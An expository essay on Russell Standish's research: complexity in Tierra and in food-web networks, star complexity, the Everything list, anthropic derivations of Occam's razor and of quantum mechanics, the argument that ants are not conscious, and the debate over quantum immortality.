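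C = ℓ − Σᵢ log₃₂nᵢ

where ℓ is the length and nᵢ is the number of instructions that could stand at position i without changing the behaviour. If only one instruction works there, the position adds a full instruction to the complexity, and if all 32 work it adds nothing. (Standish's text defines nᵢ the other way round, as the number of mutations that do change the behaviour, but the formula makes sense only on this reading.)

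He also replaced Tierra's random number generator with HAVEGE, which draws on physical unpredictability inside the computer. An ordinary generator is a short algorithm whose output only looks random. Since no algorithm can create information, he reasoned that the complexity of a Tierra run could never exceed the complexity present at the start. This is right in principle, but the starting complexity includes all of Tierra's own code, which is far longer than an 80-instruction organism, so it is hard to see how this limit could have held the organisms back.

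Powers of about 0.95 to 0.96 worked best. In the best run, which used HAVEGE, three organisms more complex than the ancestor appeared within the first 50 million steps, one of them nearly twice as complex. A fourth appeared after 4.1 billion steps, and only simple organisms arose after that. Standish called this a small pilot study, saw no open-ended growth in it, and doubted that the apparent benefit of real randomness was statistically significant.

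The other follow-up concerned neutral mutations, which leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Standish had been surprised to find very few in Tierra's family trees, because most changes to a working program break it, and one would expect a disproportionate number of the surviving changes to be harmless. In *Tierra's missing neutrality*, he recorded between 69,000 and 199,000 programs in each of three runs and compared the share of neutral mutations among single-instruction changes with the share expected by chance. Among offspring that went on to reproduce, the share was well below the chance level.

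Standish attributed the rarity of neutral mutations in Tierra to parasites, which reproduce faster than their hosts and multiply until there are too few hosts to go round. A new parasite that behaves exactly like the old ones has no advantage over them and will probably find no free host nearby. Neutral mutations were also rare in his separate model of 100 evolving RNA molecules, in which parasites bred twice as fast as hosts but only next to one. This makes his explanation plausible but doesn't prove that it holds in Tierra. The rarity could matter for open-endedness because neutral mutations let a population drift through many different programs until one of them is a single step away from something new. Standish suggested that mass extinctions might lift this restriction on neutral change, which would help to explain why new forms spread so quickly after them.

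Open-ended evolution is still a fundamental challenge, and most artificial systems reach a plateau of complexity, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025). *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers don't fully agree on how to define open-ended evolution. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) report unbounded growth of complexity in models where patterns compete on a score that a fixed formula calculates from their contents. They measure complexity by the size of the patterns, but in Tierra size grew more than sixfold while complexity did not. Size may be less misleading in their models, since changing any cell of a pattern generally changes its score, but unlike Standish, they don't count equivalent patterns.

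### From organisms to food webs

Complexity might grow in the network of relations between organisms even while the organisms themselves get simpler, so perhaps Standish had been looking for it in the wrong place. Similarly, mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy, are simpler than the free-living bacteria they descend from, but the cell as a whole is more complex than a bacterium.

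In *Complexity of Networks* (2005), Standish applied his formula to networks by writing each network as a string of bits and treating two strings as equivalent if they differ only in the numbering of the nodes. For three nodes, the string starts with 1110, which gives the number of nodes, followed by one bit for each of the three possible links. A network with a single link has three descriptions, 1110100, 1110010 and 1110001, so its complexity is 7 − log₂3, or about 5.4 bits. For larger networks, the number of descriptions is the number of ways to number the nodes divided by the number of ways that leave the network looking the same, and existing software finds the second number quickly.

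But a network with no links, or with every possible link, has only one description, so these two simple networks score the full 7 bits and rank as the most complex. Standish (2009) fixed this in *Complexity of Networks (reprise)* by recording the number of links at the start of the string. If that number is zero or the maximum, the string needs no further bits to specify where the links are. He also allowed for links of different strengths by adding them in order of strength, measuring the network at each stage and taking a weighted average.

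He then compared real networks with shuffled copies, made by reattaching the same links to random nodes. The food web of Narragansett Bay had a complexity of 58.2 bits, while its 1,000 copies averaged 39.6 bits and none matched it. Most of the other real networks were also clearly more complex than their copies. Networks that he grew by a simple rule, in which new nodes tend to attach to well-connected ones, had little or no surplus complexity, so he suspected that the surplus in real networks came from evolution.

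The first test did not support Standish's hypothesis. Standish (2010) reported in *Network Complexity of Foodwebs* that webs from Tierra, EcoLab and Webworld showed no substantial surplus. He later discovered that his software had dropped the link strengths when it saved the webs to a file. In the corrected results, which he added to the earlier paper, Tierra and EcoLab had large surpluses. Webworld still didn't, probably because its webs contained only 5 to 10 species. Tierra's webs held 250 to 400 bits, far less than the total for their hundred or so species at 150 to 200 bits each. That total counts any shared code repeatedly, but the gap is so large that the network is unlikely to contain most of Tierra's complexity.

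Four years later, in *Mechanical generation of networks with surplus complexity*, Standish (2014) found a surplus in a network that had not evolved. He took the Lorenz equations, an example of chaos, divided the space of possible states into 8,000 cells and linked the cells that the system visited in succession. The network's complexity was 560 bits, compared with 56 for its shuffled copies. He concluded that having surplus complexity is a more basic property than being a product of evolution. The comparison may overstate the role of chaos, however. The network has only 62 links, and scattering them over 8,000 nodes leaves mostly separate pairs, which are interchangeable and therefore simple. Any path that visits enough different cells might produce a similar surplus. In the same paper, Standish acknowledged that Abbe Mowshowitz had published a more general version of his network measure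 in 1968.

### Star complexity

All these numbers depend on how one writes a network down. For fully general programming languages, a theorem guarantees that changing the language shifts every complexity by at most a fixed amount. Standish's strings of bits aren't such a language, so the theorem doesn't cover them. He conjectured that practical measures nonetheless agree for large enough objects, and Standish (2025) tested this in *Is star complexity a proxy for information based complexity of graphs?*

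A star is a network in which one node links to all the others and there are no other links. One can build any network by combining stars through union (∪), which keeps every link found in either of two networks, and intersection (∩), which keeps only the links they share. A network's star complexity is the smallest number of these operations needed to build it. A network with a single link takes one operation, because the stars around its two ends share only that link.

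Finding a network's star complexity, the smallest number of operations that will build it, means trying every recipe, so Standish stopped at eight operations. Among networks within that limit, star complexity and his own measure were practically uncorrelated (0.082 for networks of 10 nodes and −0.041 for those of 22). He then devised a quick method that finds a short recipe, though not always the shortest, and applied it to 1,000 random networks of 1,000 nodes. In these, the two measures were strongly related, though not linearly.

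In April 2026 he found that he had been computing a different variant. Standish (2026), in *An improved upper bound measure of star complexity of graphs*, illustrates the mistake with a network of five nodes, which one can draw as a square with a fifth node in the middle joined to every corner. If S₀ is the star around the middle node and S₁ to S₄ are the stars around the corners, his old program found a recipe with 7 operations:

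(S₀ ∪ S₁ ∪ S₂) ∩ ((S₁ ∪ S₂) ∩ S₀ ∪ S₃ ∪ S₄)

Another recipe looks longer, with 8:

S₀ ∩ (S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ S₃ ∪ S₄) ∪ (S₁ ∪ S₂) ∩ (S₃ ∪ S₄)

But S₁ ∪ S₂ and S₃ ∪ S₄ each occur twice, so 6 operations are enough if one computes each union once and reuses the result. He wanted "circuit complexity", which allows this reuse, but had mistakenly computed "formula complexity", which counts every operation in a single written formula.

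He corrected the program and used ABC, a package that engineers use to simplify logic circuits, to look for shorter recipes. On 1,000 random networks of 500 nodes, the relation was much closer to a straight line. It still bends for the most complex networks, where he suspects ABC has the most trouble finding a short recipe. He gave no new correlations for the small networks.

The random networks are also an easy test of whether the two measures agree. A large random network almost never has any symmetry, so for a given number of nodes, Standish's measure depends on little except the number of links. The straight line may therefore show mainly that star complexity follows the number of links too. Comparing networks with equal numbers of links but different amounts of symmetry would be a harder test.

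## From a near miss in traffic to the Everything list and "Theory of Nothing"

Standish's complexity formula relies on an observer to decide which descriptions mean the same thing. He used an observer in the same way when he tried to explain why the universe is orderly enough for science to work. His interest in such questions goes back to a near miss in traffic on his bicycle in 1995, which led him to the idea of quantum immortality, as he recounts in *Theory of Nothing*.

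In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. If a cyclist's fate depends on such events, a car kills him in some branches and misses him in others. He experiences nothing after his death in the branches where he dies, so only the versions of him that survive can wonder about the outcome. The same holds for every later accident and illness. Quantum immortality is the claim that a person therefore always experiences surviving, although other people will see him die.

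In 1998 Standish learned of a theory with many more worlds. Tegmark (1997), in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically, including worlds with quite different equations from ours. In this theory, if a structure is complex enough to have self-aware parts, those parts perceive their world as real. Tegmark's proposal is an ensemble theory, in which every universe of some broad class exists and ours is one of them. To explain why we see a universe suited to life, such theories rely on the anthropic principle, the statement that what we observe must be compatible with our existence as observers.

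### The Everything list

The email forum where Standish worked out his own version began the same year, on 15 January 1998, when the computer engineer Wei Dai invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. In *ANNOUNCE*, Dai (1998) suggested asking what the set of all possible universes is, how probable each is as the universe one lives in, and why we think the future is more random than the past. He also offered three papers as a starting point. One was Tegmark's, and one was by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who imagined universes as the outputs of computer programs. The third, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was about the Doomsday argument, which holds that humanity probably has no vast future because, if it did, we would be surprisingly early among all humans.

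The Doomsday argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all observers. Members of the list disputed this rule. Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, took up a puzzle from Hal Finney, another member, in which a person can either have a very pleasant experience twice, identically, or have it once along with a slightly less pleasant one. The first option has the higher average pleasantness, but the second contains two different experiences.

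Other threads were more technical. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) looked for a rule of induction general enough to cover every possible universe. His best candidate assigned zero probability to a universe containing a device that can decide the truth of any statement in set theory, although he considered such a universe very unlikely, not impossible.

Standish says about 12 of his papers trace back to the list. He wrote the first while running UNSW's supercomputing support unit.

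### A reason to expect a simple world

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts. It works remarkably well, which is puzzling because nothing obvious forces the world to be simple. In *Why Occam's Razor*, posted in 2000 and published in 2004, Standish tried to derive the razor from an ensemble theory.

Standish begins with all infinite strings of 0s and 1s, which he calls descriptions, and gives them equal weight. Specifying one string takes information, but specifying the complete set takes none because no bits have to be chosen. In that sense, the set is equivalent to nothing. Schmidhuber's universes need a computer, at least in theory, to run their programs. Standish removes the computer and has the observer interpret the strings.

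An observer reads a string from the beginning and attaches a meaning to it. This has to happen in a finite time, so the observer reads only finitely many bits. If the first n bits settle the meaning, every string that starts with those n bits looks the same to the observer, and together such strings make up a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the whole set. A 10-bit description therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit description has a weight of 1/1,048,576. The first world is 1,024 times as likely as the second. Where several different beginnings have the same meaning s, their weights add up:

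P(s) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum covers every beginning p that the observer reads as s, and |p| is its length in bits. The complexity of the world is then −log₂P(s), essentially the measure that Standish used on Tierra. By the self-sampling assumption, we should expect to be in one of the worlds with the highest P(s) among those that can contain observers, and therefore in one of the simplest of them.

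But there are also 1,024 times as many 20-bit beginnings as 10-bit ones. If each had a different meaning, the 20-bit worlds would have the same total weight as the 10-bit worlds, and living in one of them would be no surprise. The argument needs a further reason why most long descriptions either contain no observers or look just like short ones.

### White Rabbits

The philosopher John Leslie had raised a closely related objection. If all possible universes exist, some have been orderly until now and will turn chaotic in the next minute. There seem to be far more ways for a universe to become chaotic than to stay orderly, so why should we trust any prediction? This is called the White Rabbit paradox, presumably after the rabbit in "Alice in Wonderland".

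Standish and Alastair Malcolm worked out an answer in emails on the list in July 1999. Animals have to tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock quickly and from imperfect information, so evolution has made them good at ignoring random differences. To such an observer, each compact description has many random variants that mean the same thing. Most longer descriptions therefore describe the ordinary world plus noise that the observer doesn't notice. But a description in which air molecules come together as a fire-breathing dragon would have to specify the states of some 10³⁰ molecules. Each extra bit halves a description's weight, so the chance of seeing the dragon is extremely small.

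This deals with the counting problem as long as observers treat nearly all the extra bits as noise. Standish notes that artificial neural networks have this tolerance but ordinary computer programs don't, since one wrong bit can change everything. But he explains observers' tolerance by evolution, which requires the lawful world he set out to explain. It would be cleaner to define observers as tolerant of noise. The number of bits required for a dragon also looks too high. An observer only has to see a dragon, and a description might produce that appearance in far fewer bits than it takes to list every molecule. Standish doesn't estimate how many.

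Marcus Hutter later proved a version of the razor from different assumptions, in *A Complete Theory of Everything (Will Be Subjective)* (2010). He assumes that every computable universe exists as the output of a program on one universal computer, and that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program. Among programs n bits long, 2^(n−ℓ) begin with any given program of ℓ bits, so short programs dominate here too. Hutter doesn't need the anthropic principle or a theory of how observers classify things, but he does need the common computer. Standish avoids assuming one, but then has to accept that what counts as simple depends on the observer.

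### Deriving quantum mechanics

In the second half of the paper, Standish tries to derive quantum mechanics from the same picture by adding two assumptions about consciousness. The first is that observers experience time. The second is that the simple description they inhabit covers an ensemble of possible experiences, each with its own observer, so that what happens to any one observer feels like a random draw.

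An observation splits the ensemble, written ψ, into parts, one for each outcome, with probabilities that add up to 1. Standish then defines how to add parts together. For outcomes that exclude each other, this is ordinary probability, where the chance of rolling a 1 or a 2 is the sum of the two separate chances. He extends the sum to outcomes that overlap, and multiplies the parts by numbers that represent how many observers choose each measurement. By allowing these to be complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, he shows that the ensembles form a Hilbert space, the mathematical setting of quantum theory.

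The last step concerns how ψ changes over time. If observing a system doesn't alter its physics, each part of ψ must obey the same equation as the whole, and Standish concludes that the equation is linear. The probabilities must also keep adding up to 1. Together these conditions give an equation of the same form as Schrödinger's, the basic law of change in quantum mechanics.

The weakest step is Standish's use of complex numbers. He justifies it by saying that the most general measures are complex, and that we should expect to observe the most general structures compatible with our existence. But mathematicians have even more general measures, and it isn't clear what a complex number of observers would be. He explains a negative number of observers with the example of an electron whose spin can be measured along either of two axes, which already presupposes quantum mechanics. The step matters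 because, before it, the order of two observations makes no difference in his scheme, just as in classical physics.

His derivation of quantum probabilities has a similar weakness. In quantum theory, a probability is the squared size of an inner product, a number that measures how much two states overlap. Standish puts the probabilities into his definition of the inner product, so naturally they come out again. His case for linearity is better. The physicist Steven Weinberg had tried to add nonlinear terms to quantum mechanics and found it very hard to preserve causality. Standish suggests this is probably because such terms mix up the separate outcomes. He acknowledges that he hasn't derived the rule for turning classical quantities such as position and momentum into quantum ones, which is needed to get from the general form of the theory to the equation for an actual atom.

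### Why Earth might differ from Tierra

Standish was measuring complexity in Tierra at about the same time, and he brought the two subjects together in 2000. *Evolution in the Multiverse* treats the branching of histories as the source of variation, since an organism's offspring take different forms in different branches. The anthropic principle provides the selection, because we can only find ourselves in a history that led to observers. The razor argument implies that this history most probably started with very simple organisms. A history that starts with simple organisms and ends with self-aware ones has to show growing complexity, even if evolution has no general tendency to produce it.

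A Tierra run faces no such condition, because researchers can look at the results whether or not anything interesting has evolved. A typical run may well stay simple, as his did, and so may life on other planets. The economist Robin Hanson had found the fossil record consistent with four or five "hard steps" on the way to intelligent life, each of which would normally take much longer than the age of the universe. Standish's candidates include the first replicator, sex, cells with a nucleus, multicellular bodies and possibly self-awareness. He concluded that intelligent life is probably very rare but that simple bacteria may be everywhere. His conclusion about bacteria is hard to reconcile with his listing the first replicator as a hard step.

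Standish is right that Earth's history is weak evidence of what evolution usually does, because Earth is a single case and we could not have observed one in which intelligence failed to evolve. But the anthropic principle only requires growing complexity in our own line of descent. Standish extends it to other species on Earth because he expects the process that produced us to produce them too, which still assumes some general tendency toward complexity. The argument also doesn't imply that Tierra must fail. He thought an artificial-life system might get past the hard steps if its underlying laws of physics and chemistry could evolve as well.

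### Ants

*Ants are not Conscious* (Standish 2008; final version 2013) argues that the self-sampling assumption can also be used to learn about other minds. Ants make up 15 to 20% of the mass of land animals, and a suburban garden can hold as many ants as a city holds people. If ants were conscious, a randomly chosen conscious being would be far more likely to be an ant than a human.

China has about 50 times the population of Australia, where Standish lives, so in this simple form the argument would also imply that Chinese people aren't conscious, which is absurd. He replies that one has to ask the right question. About 20% of people are Chinese, so it isn't surprising to be one of the other 80%. Being from a middle-sized country isn't surprising either, because there are so many of them. By his figures, countries of 10 to 100 million people have about 2.1 billion people in total, compared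 with about 2.4 billion in China and India combined.

He therefore asks about animals' body mass, which doesn't depend on how biologists group them. Under Damuth's law, the population density of a species with body mass m is proportional to m^(−3/4). There are also more small species than large ones. Standish combines the law with a survey of insects and concludes that the number of individual animals of mass m is proportional to m^(−3/2). If every animal above some minimum mass m₀ is conscious, the chance that a random conscious animal weighs more than 10 kg is (10 kg/m₀)^(−1/2).

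| Smallest conscious animal | Chance of weighing over 10 kg | Standish's confidence that not all animals this size or larger are conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% |
| Ant | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Pygmy shrew (mammals only) | 1 in 70 | about 90% |

He considers 90% too low to rule out consciousness in all mammals.

The confidence figures come from a doubtful calculation. Bayes's rule requires the overall probability of weighing more than 10 kg. Standish estimates this from the fact that he weighs more than 10 kg, then uses the same fact as evidence. Comparing two hypotheses directly avoids this problem. Given the chances in the table, someone who initially thinks it equally likely that all animals are conscious or that only mammals are should end up favouring the mammals-only hypothesis by about 1,400 to 1. So the conclusion still holds if one accepts the mass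 law. Standish admits that the survey covered only insects, and he extends it to animals ten billion times heavier than a nematode.

A more serious objection concerns the reference class, the set of beings from which one should regard oneself as a random sample. It may contain only beings that can introspect, or that can understand anthropic arguments. Ants can't wonder why they are ants, so they would be excluded, and our being human would be no evidence about whether they are conscious. Standish replies that he is choosing the widest class, all conscious observers, and that readers who disagree can read the paper as being about membership of the class rather than consciousness. In that case, ants could be conscious and still fall outside the class.

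*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) samples by amount of conscious experience instead of by individual. Humans arguably have more experience than other animals, so we would be likely to find ourselves human even on a planet full of conscious insects. A nematode has 302 neurons and a human about 86 billion. If experience grew in proportion to neurons, one human would count for about 280 million nematodes, but there are probably over 50 billion nematodes for every human. Experience would have to grow faster than the number of neurons for humans to outweigh them. Nobody knows whether it does, but Standish's argument requires every conscious animal to count equally, and he gives no reason why they should.

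His method also implies that we should expect to belong to a rare species, yet about six billion humans were alive when he wrote. He answers that humans were scarce for most of their history, so their total over time may be similar to that of other species our size.

### The book

Standish brought most of these ideas together in *Theory of Nothing*, a paperback published by Booksurge Australia in 2006. On the HPCoders website, he explains that he assumes both that everything exists and that the reality we observe must be compatible with our existence within it. The title comes from his observation that the more a theory includes, the less it predicts, so a theory that included everything would predict nothing. The second assumption allows him to make predictions because it connects the laws of physics with the psychology of observers.

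Discussions on the Everything list were technical and often referred back to earlier ones, and nobody had time to write an introduction for newcomers. In "Theory of Nothing", Standish also tried to provide one and to relate the discussions to the wider philosophical literature. He offers the book as a free PDF. It found some devoted readers. Lennart Nilsson translated it into Swedish, and it inspired a poem by Austin Torney and an anonymous piece of fiction.

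In the book Standish also argues that brains exploit noise. Engineers design computers to suppress random errors, but a brain may use random activity to come up with ideas that a fixed procedure would miss. He concludes that the mind is not strictly a computation. Noise may well help a brain, but his conclusion depends on a narrow meaning of "computation", since one can connect a computer to a source of physical randomness, as Standish did with Tierra.

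### The dispute over quantum immortality

Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation still disagree about the idea that first drew Standish to the subject. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, Tegmark and others think one should always expect to survive, because one can only be in a branch where one is alive. Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace think the branches make no difference, and that one should expect death just as one would in a single world governed by chance.

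Jacques Mallah, another member of the list, debated the question with Standish there and published his case in 2009 as *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply "Quantum Immortality"*. One of his arguments is about the weight of the surviving branches. If a device has a 50% chance of killing you each minute, then after ten minutes the branches in which you survive have 1/1,024 of the original weight. The weight of the other branches isn't transferred to them, so there is much less of your experience than before. Mallah holds that this decrease is what death means in many worlds, and that the existence of a few survivors is no reason to expect to be one.

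He also argues from age. If people lived forever, and later moments carried as much weight as earlier ones, almost all of their experience would come after the normal human lifespan. In a life of a million years, a randomly chosen moment has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in the first century. We find ourselves at ordinary ages, which would be very unlikely if we were immortal.

Standish answers by distinguishing two forms of the self-sampling assumption. Mallah uses the absolute form, which treats the present moment as a random sample from all moments of experience. Standish prefers the relative form, which starts from the present moment and samples the next from among those that continue it. No next moment follows death, so death is never in the sample. It is also not odd to be 30, because even someone who will live for a million years has to be 30 first.

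The relative form answers the argument from age but not the argument from weight, because it assumes there will be a next moment to sample, and Mallah denies that one is entitled to expect this. Standish also relies on absolute sampling elsewhere, for both the razor and the ants. One could combine relative and absolute sampling by sampling a life first and then going through its moments in order, but one would need a reason to treat lives and moments differently. The question of what an agent should expect to experience next is still open, and *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) makes it the starting point for an approach to the foundations of physics.

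Even on the relative form, immortality doesn't clearly follow. Tegmark has pointed out that the thought experiment requires an abrupt change from life to death, whereas people usually lose consciousness gradually. A dying person may always have a next moment, but could be a little less conscious in each one.
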